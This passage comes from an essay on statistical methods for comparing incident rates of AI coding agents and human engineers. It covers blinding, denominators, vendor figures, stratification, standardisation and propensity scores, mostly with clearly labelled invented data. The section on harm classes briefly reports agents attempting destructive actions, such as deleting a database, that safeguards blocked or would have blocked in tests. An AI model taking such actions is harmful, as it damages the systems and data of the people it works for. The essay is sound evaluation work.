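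Reviewers who decide what counts as an incident should not know who did the work. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of 83 medical trials, comparing assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with assessors in the same trial who did not. Knowing the treatment made its odds ratio about 14% more favourable. The effect is larger when assessors must use judgement. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, trials without blinded assessors exaggerated benefits on subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with odds ratios 36% more favourable, while an analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes showed almost no difference. Blinding therefore matters more when deciding whether a slow web page is an incident than whether the whole site went down.

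Removing the author's name may not be enough to blind a reviewer. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether software could tell agents' commits from people's after they had removed all explicit signatures. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector ranked the agent's as more agent-like about 86% of the time. Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of its description, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. With only the code change, the figure fell to about 72%. An evaluator should therefore hide the descriptions as well as the names, and could check how well the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess whether an agent or a person wrote each change.

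Another remedy is to count only outcomes that are hard to miss. Núñez and Matthews rank medical outcomes by how easily detection bias affects them, from death, which it hardly affects, to self-reported headaches and anxiety. At a software company, detection bias would affect counts of hour-long outages much less than counts of "confusing code." But severe outcomes are rare, so the company may need years of records to compare how often agents and people cause them.

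Núñez and Matthews also recommend testing for detection bias with a negative control outcome, which is one that the treatment cannot affect but that people discover in the same way as the outcome of interest. The software company could count faults that were already in a file before the latest change. If it finds more of these old faults in files that agents have changed, it may be inspecting the agents' work more closely. But the agents may have worked on worse files, and Núñez and Matthews warn that confounding can produce the same pattern.

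### Harm, near misses and blocked attempts

Events also differ in how much harm they cause. Hospitals often grade harm with letters. *The Use of Medical Imaging Request Forms as Trigger Tools* applied a scale in which category F means temporary harm that required or prolonged a hospital stay. The invented company could use a simpler scale.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Customers suffer a loss that the company cannot reverse | A change permanently deletes customers' files |
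| Minor harm | The service fails, but the company can restore it fully | Payments fail for ten minutes |
| Near miss | Somebody makes an error and somebody catches it in time | A reviewer finds the fault before release |
| Blocked attempt | An automatic safeguard stops a harmful action | The system refuses a command to delete a database |

Only the first two classes are incidents under the company's protocol. The company should still record the other two but report all four separately, because people and agents leave different records. A permission system may log every command it refuses an agent, while an engineer who types a dangerous command and deletes it before pressing Enter leaves no record. Counting blocked attempts as incidents would therefore make agents look worse relative to people because their attempts are better recorded.

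The same behaviour can also be classed differently under different safeguards. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth, all from tests run without its existing protections, and checked whether those protections would have stopped them. The filters it uses when its coding agent runs without step-by-step approval would have blocked two of the three. Those two would then have counted as blocked attempts instead of harm, although the models would have behaved no better. Harm is the more useful count for a company that wants to know how safe its current arrangement is, but blocked attempts are more informative if it is considering loosening its safeguards.

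### Choosing the denominator

Incident reports usually come without a denominator. *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, points out that they give the number of incidents that happened but not the number that could have happened. The evaluator has to supply this second number, the exposure, and can measure it in several units.

| Unit of exposure | Main problem |
|---|---|
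| Action, such as one command | Logs seldom include people's actions, and one agent may take fifty steps where another takes five |
| Session | An agent's session can last minutes or days, and people have no clear equivalent |
| Change | The author decides how many changes to make out of one job |
| Completed task | It leaves out jobs that went so badly that nobody finished them |
| Hour of work | An agent that does the same job ten times as fast appears ten times as dangerous |
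| Unit of value | Somebody has to estimate the value, and the estimate may depend on who did the work |

Counting changes is the most common way to measure exposure for code, because software records them automatically, but the count is easy to distort. Suppose engineers and an agent each do 1,000 jobs of equal difficulty, and ten jobs on each side lead to one incident each. If the engineers write one change per job and the agent splits every job into five, the incident rate per change is 1% for the engineers and 0.2% for the agent, even though their rates per job are the same.

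*Invented data: the same jobs, divided differently*

| Who did the work | Jobs | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per change | Incidents per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The agent appears five times as safe per change. Customers would see no difference, because they get the same work done and have ten incidents either way.

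Agents may also put more work into each change, which makes their incident rate per change look worse. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected, the median size was 60 lines for Claude Code and 21 for people. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, describes a team that used Claude to move 33 interfaces to a new system in five pull requests, one of which covered 21 interfaces. A single incident in that project would have meant a rate of 20% per pull request, compared with 3% if each interface had had its own pull request.

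Hours are a good measure of exposure when risk builds up with time, as in monitoring a running system, but they work poorly for coding. Salesforce estimates that its migration would have taken 231 person-days by hand, and the team finished in 13 days. If both methods caused the same number of incidents, the faster one would have a much higher rate per day.

Measuring work by its value would in principle solve these problems, because a large job would count for more than a small one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the size of a pull request by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. An evaluator could divide incidents by these estimated hours, which don't depend on how fast the agent worked. But the estimates are based on the finished code, so an agent that writes a needlessly complicated solution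 gets credit for extra hours. Estimating the time from the original request would avoid this.

For most comparisons, the best denominator is the number of jobs requested, with each job counted when work on it begins, whether or not anyone finishes it. This fits the protocol, which starts counting at assignment, and neither the agent nor the engineer can change the number by dividing the work differently. The invented company's figures assume that each request leads to one change. If that stopped being true, the company would have to count requests instead of changes.

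### What companies report about incidents per pull request

Several companies have published figures on incidents per pull request, and all have a commercial interest in the subject. Salesforce and Cortex sell software that they present as helping companies use AI. Faros, which published *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), sells tools for measuring engineering work, and Honeycomb, which published *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, sells monitoring software.

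| Company | Incidents per pull request | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Down 47.1% | Customer-facing incidents across its engineering organisation in April 2026 and April 2025 |
| Cortex | Up 23.5% | "Multiple organizations" in late 2025 and a year or so earlier |
| Faros | Up 242.7% | Each team's two quarters of highest AI use and its two quarters of lowest use |
| Honeycomb | Down about 32%, then up about 16% | Its own first and second quarters of 2026, each against a 2024 baseline |

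The percentages in the table are calculated from Honeycomb's separate figures for incidents and throughput. Honeycomb now concludes that incidents have grown about in line with the number of changes. In the first quarter of 2026, it had 32 incidents, 1.7 times its baseline, while its output of pull requests was 2.5 times the baseline. In the second quarter, incidents rose to 53, 2.9 times the baseline, while throughput stayed roughly flat. A reader who saw only the first quarter's figures might conclude that AI had made each change safer.

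The size of the fall in Salesforce's incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Incidents per pull request fell by about 47%, but each developer merged 79% more pull requests than a year earlier, so incidents per developer fell by only about 5% (0.529 × 1.79 ≈ 0.95). Each developer also completed 50.8% more work items, which implies a fall of about 37% per work item. The fall per pull request may partly reflect smaller or more numerous pull requests.

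The Faros figure is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that it seems to conflict with Faros' other figures. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If both numbers described the same totals, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet Faros found that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. Faros calculated percentage changes team by team, so teams that started with very few incidents may have pulled the average up, or the figures may cover different teams. The report describes the increase as a more than threefold rise in the probability of an incident, but Faros corrects this on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page to "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, and Faros has not yet tested how much of the increase in the ratio this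 explains.

Cortex provides the least detail. It does not state how many organisations supplied data. It gives the period as the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, but Datta (2025) announced the results in *Our Engineering in the Age of AI* on 12 November, about halfway through that last quarter.

These companies compare whole organisations or teams before and after AI use increased, rather than agent work with human work task by task. Staff, products and review practices may have changed over the same period. In the Faros data, AI agents independently opened fewer than 1% of pull requests, so the figure mostly concerns people working with AI. Honeycomb quotes a direct comparison from the software company Intercom, whose engineers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. But Honeycomb warns that easier changes may go through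 automatic approval, leaving people with the harder ones.

### Work that a person and an agent share

To make such a comparison, a company has to know who did each piece of work, but its software records may be wrong about this. Agents often sign commits as co-authors, but users can turn the signature off. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models generated all 2,778 commits, yet 83.3% appeared under human accounts. One of Honeycomb's heaviest Claude Code users had no commits with an AI signature. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that relying on a single kind of evidence can undercount an agent's commits by a factor of up to 30.

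Agent changes that lack a signature are counted as human work. Suppose half of the invented agent's 16,000 routine changes had no signature and caused incidents at the same rate as the rest. The agent's measured rate would still be 0.20%, but the measured human rate would fall from 0.30% to 0.23%, because the human baseline would now include 28 incidents in 12,000 changes. The agent's rate would then appear 14% lower than the human rate, instead of 33% lower. If engineers removed signatures mainly from work they had heavily corrected, the agent's measured rate would change too.

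Detection software can't reliably restore authorship labels afterwards. Horikawa and colleagues ran their detectors on a realistic mix of commits, 5.9% of which carried agent signatures. At most a third of the commits that any detector flagged had such a signature. They advise agent developers to record authorship when the agent commits the code.

Even perfect labels don't settle how to count joint work. An engineer may plan a change, let the agent write it and then rewrite half of it. Honeycomb estimated in spring 2026 that 95% of its engineers used AI, but that at least 63% of pull requests and 75% of new lines involved it, so the "AI share" depended on the unit. The protocol's rule of first assignment determines how to count hand-offs. Jobs that a person and an agent share from the start are better treated as a third category, because splitting the blame for each incident would require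 tracing the fault to particular lines of code, which introduces its own errors.

The company has to apply whatever rule it adopts to both incidents and exposure. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs alone, with 5 incidents, and shares another 1,000 with engineers, with 15 incidents. If the company attributes all 20 incidents to the agent but counts only the jobs it did alone, the rate is 2%. If it counts all the jobs the agent took part in, the rate is 1%. Reporting the two kinds of work separately gives 0.5% for the agent alone and 1.5% for shared jobs, whose rate may be higher because they are harder.

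## Comparing like with like by sorting tasks into strata

Agents and people still do different tasks, even when an evaluator counts incidents and exposure the same way for both. The oldest remedy is to sort tasks into strata, or groups of similar difficulty, compare agents with people within each group, and then standardise the results. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the problems arise in sorting the tasks.

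### How much depends on the task

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 attempts by coding agents to fix software issues, often with several attempts at the same issue. It used the intraclass correlation to measure how strongly outcomes cluster by task. This is about 0 if two attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. It was 0.71 or more in every corpus. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) studied 45,769 tasks that one agent had attempted about five times each. The agent succeeded on every attempt at half of the tasks, failed on every attempt at a third, and had mixed results on only 17.7%.

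When outcomes depend this much on the task, a difference in case mix can easily outweigh a difference in skill. Both studies counted failures to fix an issue, which are far more common than faults in a live service. Live incidents probably cluster less on particular tasks, because chance plays a larger part in rare events.

### Measuring difficulty before anyone starts

The evaluator should grade each task using only information available when work on it began. The grading could look like this for the invented company.

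| Characteristic | Possible grades | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected human time | Under 15 minutes, up to 1 hour, up to 4 hours, longer | Long tasks offer more chances for error |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo, slow to undo, permanent | Users may keep permanent changes for themselves |
| Systems affected | One, two or three, more | A fault can spread to systems the author never looked at |
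| Age of the code | Under five years, older | Fewer people remember how old code works |
| Urgency | Ordinary, emergency | People often handle emergencies, with less time for review |

Expected human time has the best evidence behind it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise and used their times as a scale for what AI could do. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of the same kind of task purely from which AI models succeeded at it. These estimates rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Time bands should therefore grow by multiples, as they do in the table, which uses the bands from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues.

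OpenAI also groups its agents' research tasks by expected human time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. So in the longer bands, results attributed to the agent more often come from an agent with a person's help.

A person or an AI model can estimate these times and grades from the original request and the code as it stood when the request was made, without knowing who got the task or how it went. A model can grade years of old requests cheaply, but the evaluator should check a sample against engineers' estimates. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, to estimate human time from task descriptions, the estimates for SWE-bench Verified bunched together and barely separated the longer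 time bands.

Requests also leave out much of what makes a task hard. Researchers usually test difficulty measures by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a more favourable forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts that ignored the task and used only each agent's average success reached 0.718. Forecasts based on the problem statement alone reached 0.786, and those for which the model also saw the repository, the tests and the solution reached 0.845.

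Al-Haque and Johnson found an even larger gap. Features of the request's wording gave an AUC of only 0.60, compared with 0.84 for features of the repository, such as its number of files and folders, and 0.85 for features of a known correct fix. This helps evaluators, because they have the repository before work starts but not the fix. The forecasts may have been accurate partly because the same repositories also appeared in the training data, but that isn't a problem for a company grading tasks in its own code.

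A high AUC can be misleading. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.715, because differences between agents were enough to rank many of the outcomes. When they predicted difficulty on 17 benchmarks before any agent had run, the rank correlation with measured difficulty was 0.40, and only 0.23 on benchmarks missing from the training data. Strata built from requests will probably capture some but not all of the difficulty.

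Past results predict much better than simple features of the issue text. In the data of Srinivasan and colleagues, the share of other attempts at the same task that had succeeded gave an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.56 for the text features. *DARE* (2026) defines a task's difficulty as the failure rate of several coding agents. That works for benchmarks, but a company rarely makes the same change twice. The measure would also be circular if it included the agent under evaluation, because that agent's failures would make tasks count as harder, and the adjustment would then discount those failures.

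Tasks that are easy for people may be hard for agents. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that required changing at most ten lines in a single file and that human annotators expected to take less than an hour. None of the 19 agents in the study solved any of them. In ten of the tasks, the best agents misjudged where to change the code or how much of it to change, often fixing a symptom and leaving its cause.

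The kind of difficulty the strata must capture depends on the evaluator's choice among the three estimands. Tasks in the same stratum should be equally risky for engineers if the evaluator wants to estimate how engineers would have done on the agent's tasks, and equally risky for the agent if the evaluator wants to estimate how the agent would do on the engineers' tasks. A company considering expanding its use of agents needs the second estimate, so it can't rely on engineers' sense of what is easy.

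### Why the finished change is a poor guide

The number of lines in a change depends partly on who writes it. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected, Claude Code's median commit was almost three times as long as people's. Sorting changes by line count can therefore mislead evaluators, who are often tempted to use it because software records it automatically.

Suppose an agent and a group of engineers each do 1,000 easy jobs, with 10 incidents, and 1,000 hard jobs, with 50 incidents, so they are equally safe. All the hard jobs lead to large code changes. The engineers' easy jobs all lead to small changes, but the agent writes so much code that half of its easy jobs lead to large ones.

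*Invented data: equally safe work, sorted by the size of the finished change*

| Finished change | Agent: changes | Agent: incidents | Agent: rate | Engineers: changes | Engineers: incidents | Engineers: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Large | 1,500 | 55 | 3.7% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

The agent now appears safer on large changes only because it has filled that row with easy jobs. Adjusting for size can also hide harm if long-winded code causes faults, because comparing only changes of equal length leaves out the extra faults that come from the agent writing longer code.

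An analyst may hold the causes of an outcome fixed but not the effects of the treatment. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces this rule to Edward Simpson's 1951 paper. Simpson imagined a baby playing with a pack of cards and dirtying mostly the red cards and the court cards. If someone sorts the pack into clean and dirty cards, colour and rank appear to be related within each pile, although they are unrelated in the whole pack. Simpson then relabelled the same numbers as a medical treatment, its outcome and the patient's sex, and this time splitting the table gave the right answer. An analyst therefore can't decide from the numbers alone whether to split them.

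Time taken has the same defect as size. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each of the 19 agents took more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, by between 14% and 112%. When they compared different agents on the same task, the pattern reversed, and successful runs averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. The number of steps depends on both how hard the task is and how thoroughly the agent works, so sorting tasks by it would mix the two.

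These measurements can still help explain why an agent causes more incidents, once the evaluator has established that it does. The sizes of changes engineers made before the agent arrived can also help predict how large a job a new request is. If users later edit difficulty labels, the evaluator should use the original labels from the ticket history.

### Standardising in both directions

In 1844 the actuary Francis Neison told the Statistical Society of London that comparing the average age at death in two districts was misleading if one had an older population. He proposed two remedies, which Keiding and Clayton identify as direct and indirect standardisation. In a later paper, he counted 357 deaths among people "of intemperate habits", about 3.25 times the 110 he calculated would have occurred at the general population's death rates for the same ages.

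The same calculation works for agents. In stratum $i$, let $a_i$ be the number of tasks the agent did and $h_i$ the number people did, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the incident rates of the agent and of people. Indirect standardisation applies people's rates to the agent's tasks, which gives the number of incidents to expect if people had done them. The standardised incident ratio is the agent's observed number divided by this expected number:

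$$
\text{standardised incident ratio} = \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sum_i a_i q_i}
$$

*Indirect standardisation at the invented company*

| Kind of change | Agent's changes | Engineers' rate | Expected incidents | Observed incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 16,000 | 0.30% | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 3,500 | 0.80% | 28 | 35 | 1.25 |
| Complex | 500 | 3.00% | 15 | 25 | 1.67 |
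| All | 20,000 | – | 91 | 92 | 1.01 |

Direct standardisation applies both sides' rates to one chosen case mix. If $w_i$ is the share of that mix in stratum $i$, the standardised rates are

$$
\text{agent: } \sum_i w_i p_i, \qquad \text{people: } \sum_i w_i q_i
$$

If the agent had made the engineers' changes, it would have had 4,000 × 0.2% + 10,000 × 1% + 6,000 × 5% = 408 incidents, compared with the engineers' actual 272. If it had made all 40,000 changes, it would have had 20,000 × 0.2% + 13,500 × 1% + 6,500 × 5% = 500 incidents, and the engineers would have had 363 on the same changes.

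| Case mix | Agent's rate | Engineers' rate | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own (crude) | 0.46% | 1.36% | −0.90 | 0.34 |
| The agent's | 0.46% | 0.455% | +0.005 | 1.01 |
| The engineers' | 2.04% | 1.36% | +0.68 | 1.50 |
| All changes | 1.25% | 0.91% | +0.34 | 1.38 |

The agent isn't safer than the engineers on any of the three common case mixes. The ratios can be read causally only if what Keiding and Clayton call conditional exchangeability holds, meaning that within each stratum, the changes given to the agent and those given to engineers would be equally risky if the same side did both.

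The expected number also completes the split of the crude difference. The engineers' rate on the agent's changes, $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$, is 91 in 20,000, or 0.455%, so in percentage points

$$
\underbrace{0.46 - 1.36}_{-0.90} = \underbrace{(0.46 - 0.455)}_{+0.005} + \underbrace{(0.455 - 1.36)}_{-0.905}
$$

The crude ratio of 0.34 is the standardised ratio of 1.01 multiplied by 0.33. The second factor means that the engineers' own rate would fall to 0.33 times its current level if they had the agent's case mix. The agent's easier work therefore accounts for its entire advantage and slightly more. The statistician Olli Miettinen split the ratio in the same way in 1972.

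In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed another split, which treats the two sides symmetrically by using the average of their case mixes. It gives −0.90 = +0.34 − 1.24. Both splits are correct, but they use different case mixes, so an evaluator who reports one should say which case mix it uses.

Indirect standardisation needs only the total of the agent's incidents, because it takes the rate for each stratum from people, who usually have the longer record. The direct result on the engineers' mix is more sensitive to small counts, because complex changes account for 300 of the 408 predicted incidents and the agent's rate for them comes from only 25 incidents in 500 changes. With 20 incidents instead of 25, the prediction would be 348 and the ratio 1.28. Confidence intervals express this uncertainty, but readers should also know which stratum it comes from.

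Under the indirect method, each agent's ratio depends on its own case mix, as *Direct risk standardisation* explains for hospitals. Suppose the company buys a second agent that has the same incident rate as the first on each kind of change, but users give it the engineers' present case mix. Its standardised incident ratio would be 1.50 and the first agent's 1.01, so a buyer might wrongly conclude that the first is better. Udny Yule complained of this problem in 1934, calling the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". To compare several agents with one another, an evaluator should apply all their rates to one fixed case mix.

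### What a single ratio hides

Compared with engineers, the agent prevents 16 incidents on routine changes and causes 17 extra ones on moderate and complex changes. The overall ratio is 1.01 because these effects nearly cancel out. If engineers took back the moderate and complex changes and their incident rates stayed the same, incidents on these 20,000 changes would fall from 92 to 75.

The agent is better at one kind of work and worse at another, which is the most useful finding in the data for decisions about delegation. None of the three standardised ratios shows this difference. A ratio of 1.38 for all changes could also come from an agent that was 38% worse at everything, and a company should treat that agent quite differently.

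Kitagawa warned that no summary figure can replace a detailed comparison of the separate rates, and Yule doubted the value of an average when the ratios being averaged differ widely. Al-Haque and Johnson similarly recommend reporting an agent's benchmark results for each quarter of the tasks, from easiest to hardest. An evaluator should print the table of strata beside any standardised ratio, and should put the table first if some strata have ratios above 1 and others below 1.

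### Coarse strata and empty ones

If strata are too coarse, tasks within the same stratum still differ in difficulty. The Danish economist Harald Westergaard gave an example of this problem in 1882, which Keiding and Clayton reproduce. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors in Westergaard's data died. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, there would have been 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors' mortality went from 13% above expectation to 13% below it.

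The invented company's "complex" row could hide a similar difference. Suppose half of the engineers' 6,000 complex changes affected several systems and caused 150 of the 180 incidents, a rate of 5%, while the other half affected one system and had a rate of 1%. Suppose also that only 100 of the agent's 500 complex changes affected several systems. At those rates, engineers would have had 5 + 4 = 9 incidents on the agent's complex changes instead of 15. The expected total would fall from 91 to 85, and the standardised incident ratio would rise from 1.01 to 1.08. Coarse strata therefore make the agent look safer relative to engineers than it is when users give it the lower-risk tasks within each stratum.

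AI may make this problem worse, because its reliability can differ sharply between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents an AI system as reliable near scattered points of knowledge and unreliable in the gaps between them, and users can't see where the gaps are. In the model, more training narrows the gaps but leaves them just as uneven relative to one another. The model is theoretical, but if it is roughly right, an agent's incident rate in a stratum is an average over safe and dangerous tasks. That rate could change if users began sending the agent different tasks from the same stratum.

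Finer strata reduce these differences, but each stratum soon has too little data. Combining all the grades for time, reversibility, systems, age and urgency gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 strata, so the agent's 92 incidents would average fewer than one per stratum. One incident can also greatly change the result when a stratum contains few changes by engineers. Suppose engineers made ten changes in a stratum and the agent made 500. If none of the engineers' changes caused an incident, the expected number of incidents for the agent would be zero. If one did, the engineers' rate would be 10% and the expected number for the agent would be 50.

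In some strata, one side will have no tasks. If the agent made changes of a kind that engineers never made, the evaluator has no human rate to apply to them. If the company bars the agent from making permanent changes, the evaluator can't learn from the company's records how the agent would do on them, however they arrange the strata. Comparisons need overlap, meaning that people and agents each sometimes do every kind of task compared. An evaluator who drops the strata without overlap should say so, because the result then covers fewer tasks than the protocol specified.

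In 1959, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised a well-known way to pool many thin strata. Their method averages the strata's odds ratios, giving more weight to strata with more information. It is stable even when individual strata have very few events, but the average is hard to interpret unless the ratios are similar. On the invented data it gives an odds ratio of 1.26, which matches none of the three standardised comparisons. Like them, it does not show the agent's advantage on routine changes.

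Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. This is a sensible check, but there may be too little data to divide that far, and a stable result doesn't rule out a cause that nobody recorded. To choose its strata, the company could use records of changes that engineers made before the agent arrived, looking for characteristics that predicted incidents and that users now consider when they delegate. Those records contain no incidents by the agent, so the evaluator can't pick strata that favour one side. But they show only what is risky for engineers, so the evaluator must use judgement to add any characteristic that engineers suspect is hard for agents. The evaluator can then merge neighbouring grades where engineers had few incidents, write the strata into the protocol, and also report the result for one coarser and one finer division.

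Regression can use more characteristics without dividing the data into as many strata. *Direct risk standardisation* describes using logistic regression to estimate each patient's risk from several characteristics, then adding up the risks to get the expected number. The regression can use estimated minutes directly, without time bands. The evaluator should fit the model to people's tasks alone and then apply it to the agent's, an approach that Keiding and Clayton trace to papers by Peters in 1941 and Belson in 1956. If the agent's tasks were included in the fit, its own incidents would raise the number expected of people. The regression also gives estimates for kinds of task that people never did, but these assume that the pattern in people's other tasks still holds.

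## Using propensity scores when there are many task characteristics

Five task characteristics already produced 144 strata, far too many for an agent with 92 incidents. Users also notice other characteristics when they delegate, such as the programming language, the quality of the existing tests and how clear the request is. A propensity score condenses all of these characteristics into one number, the probability that a task with given characteristics goes to the agent. The evaluator can then compare tasks with similar scores, even if they differ on some characteristics.

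### What Rosenbaum and Rubin proved

Let $X$ stand for a task's recorded characteristics, and let $A = 1$ again mean that the task went to the agent. The propensity score is

$$
e(x) = \Pr(A = 1 \mid X = x)
$$

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that among tasks with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution on both sides:

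$$
X \perp A \mid e(X)
$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The score is the probability of delegation given everything in $X$, so once we know the score, $X$ gives no further information about who got the task.

Suppose users give the agent a quarter of the 1,000 changes to payment code and a quarter of the 3,000 changes to internal reports. The agent then has 250 payment changes and 750 report changes, and the engineers have 750 and 2,250. Payment changes make up 25% of the work for both the agent and the engineers. The evaluator can therefore pool the two kinds of change and compare incident rates directly, even if payment changes are much riskier.

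Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that adjusting for the score is enough whenever adjusting for all the recorded characteristics would be enough. Their condition, called strong ignorability, has two parts:

$$
(Y^1, Y^0) \perp A \mid X \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 < e(x) < 1 \text{ for every } x
$$

The first part is conditional exchangeability, which standardisation also requires. It means that among tasks with the same recorded characteristics, users' choices are unrelated to how the tasks would turn out. The second part is overlap. If both hold, the difference between the agent's and people's incident rates at a given score is an unbiased estimate of the agent's average effect at that score. Rosenbaum and Rubin also assume that a task's result does not depend on who does the other tasks. That assumption would fail if a large number of agent changes made reviewers careless.

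The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first condition holds. If engineers keep certain tasks for unrecorded reasons, tasks with equal scores still differ, and the evaluator needs separate tests for these hidden differences. The method can work when the records are good. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* applied propensity scores to a job-training programme whose effect was known from a randomised experiment, and came close to the experimental result using comparison groups from outside the experiment. This result is encouraging, though it comes from only one programme.

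### Choosing characteristics and fitting the score

The evaluator chooses the characteristics, estimates the propensity score, inspects overlap, matches or weights the tasks, checks balance, and only then compares incident rates. Every characteristic must be set before the task is assigned, so the evaluator can't use the size of the finished change.

The usual model is a logistic regression:

$$
\log \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_k x_k
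$$

The left-hand side is called the logit of the score. The regression predicts who got each task and doesn't use incident data. If difficulty is the only characteristic, we don't need a regression, because the score is the agent's share of the changes at each difficulty level. At the invented company, it is 16,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.80 for routine changes, 3,500 ÷ 13,500 = 0.26 for moderate ones and 500 ÷ 6,500 = 0.08 for complex ones.

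A propensity score is useful because it balances the characteristics that affect incidents. AUC doesn't measure that balance, only how well the model predicts delegation. The three scores above have an AUC of 0.82, and adding the name of the engineer who received each request would probably raise it, but that wouldn't show that the balance had improved. The textbook chapter *Propensity Scores* advises against using AUC to choose the model, and warns that variables which predict treatment without being confounders can bias the result.

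Suppose one pilot team delegated 500 complex changes to the agent and wrote another 500 by hand, while the other teams wrote 5,500 by hand and delegated none. A propensity model that includes the team gives complex changes a score of 0.5 inside the pilot team and 0 outside it. The model predicts delegation very well, but it leaves the other teams' 5,500 changes with no agent changes to compare them to. If the teams work on similar code with similar reviewers, the evaluator should leave the team variable out of the model. If the pilot team's code is more fragile, the team is a confounder and has to stay in the model, and the lack of overlap is a real limitation of the data.

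Advice conflicts on which variables to include in a propensity score. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, consider it reasonable to include any variable known to affect either the treatment or the outcome, because if some subset of the variables is enough to remove confounding, the full set is too. But if the records contain no such subset, adding variables that affect only delegation can increase bias. Adjusting for these variables removes the harmless differences between users' choices, so a larger share of the remaining differences comes from unrecorded reasons for delegating. Evaluators of agents can seldom be sure that their records are complete, so they should include whatever might plausibly affect incidents and leave out what affects only delegation.

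Within that limit, a detailed model is better than a simple one. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, recommend including combinations of characteristics, because users may react more strongly to a combination, such as old code in an emergency, than to either characteristic alone. They also note that as a model becomes more predictive, scores move towards 0 and 1 and estimates become less precise. To check the fit, they suggest sorting cases into tenths by score and comparing the predicted share of treated cases in each tenth with the actual share.

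### Weighting tasks by their scores

Once every task has a score, the evaluator can weight the tasks so that the agent's tasks and the humans' tasks represent the same body of work. Users give the agent one in 13 complex changes, so each one it made has to count as 13 to represent them all. This is called inverse probability weighting, because the weight is 1 divided by the probability that the task went to whichever of the two did it.

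The choice of weights determines the target population of tasks on which the agent and people are compared. Li and colleagues derive all these weights from a function $h(x)$, which sets how much each kind of task counts in that population. The agent's tasks get the weight $h(x)/e(x)$ and people's tasks get $h(x)/(1-e(x))$.

| Tasks the result refers to | $h(x)$ | Weight on an agent's task | Weight on a person's task |
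|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | $1$ | $1/e$ | $1/(1-e)$ |
| The agent's tasks | $e$ | $1$ | $e/(1-e)$ |
| People's tasks | $1-e$ | $(1-e)/e$ | $1$ |
| Overlap population | $e(1-e)$ | $1-e$ | $e$ |

Each side's weighted incident rate is the total weight of its tasks that led to incidents, divided by the total weight of all its tasks. The next table gives the results for the invented company, with the agent's weight before the engineers' in each pair.

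| Tasks | Routine | Moderate | Complex | Agent's rate | Engineers' rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 / 5 | 3.86 / 1.35 | 13 / 1.08 | 1.25% | 0.91% | 1.38 |
| The agent's | 1 / 4 | 1 / 0.35 | 1 / 0.08 | 0.46% | 0.455% | 1.01 |
| The engineers' | 0.25 / 1 | 2.86 / 1 | 12 / 1 | 2.04% | 1.36% | 1.50 |
| Overlap population | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.89% | 0.71% | 1.25 |

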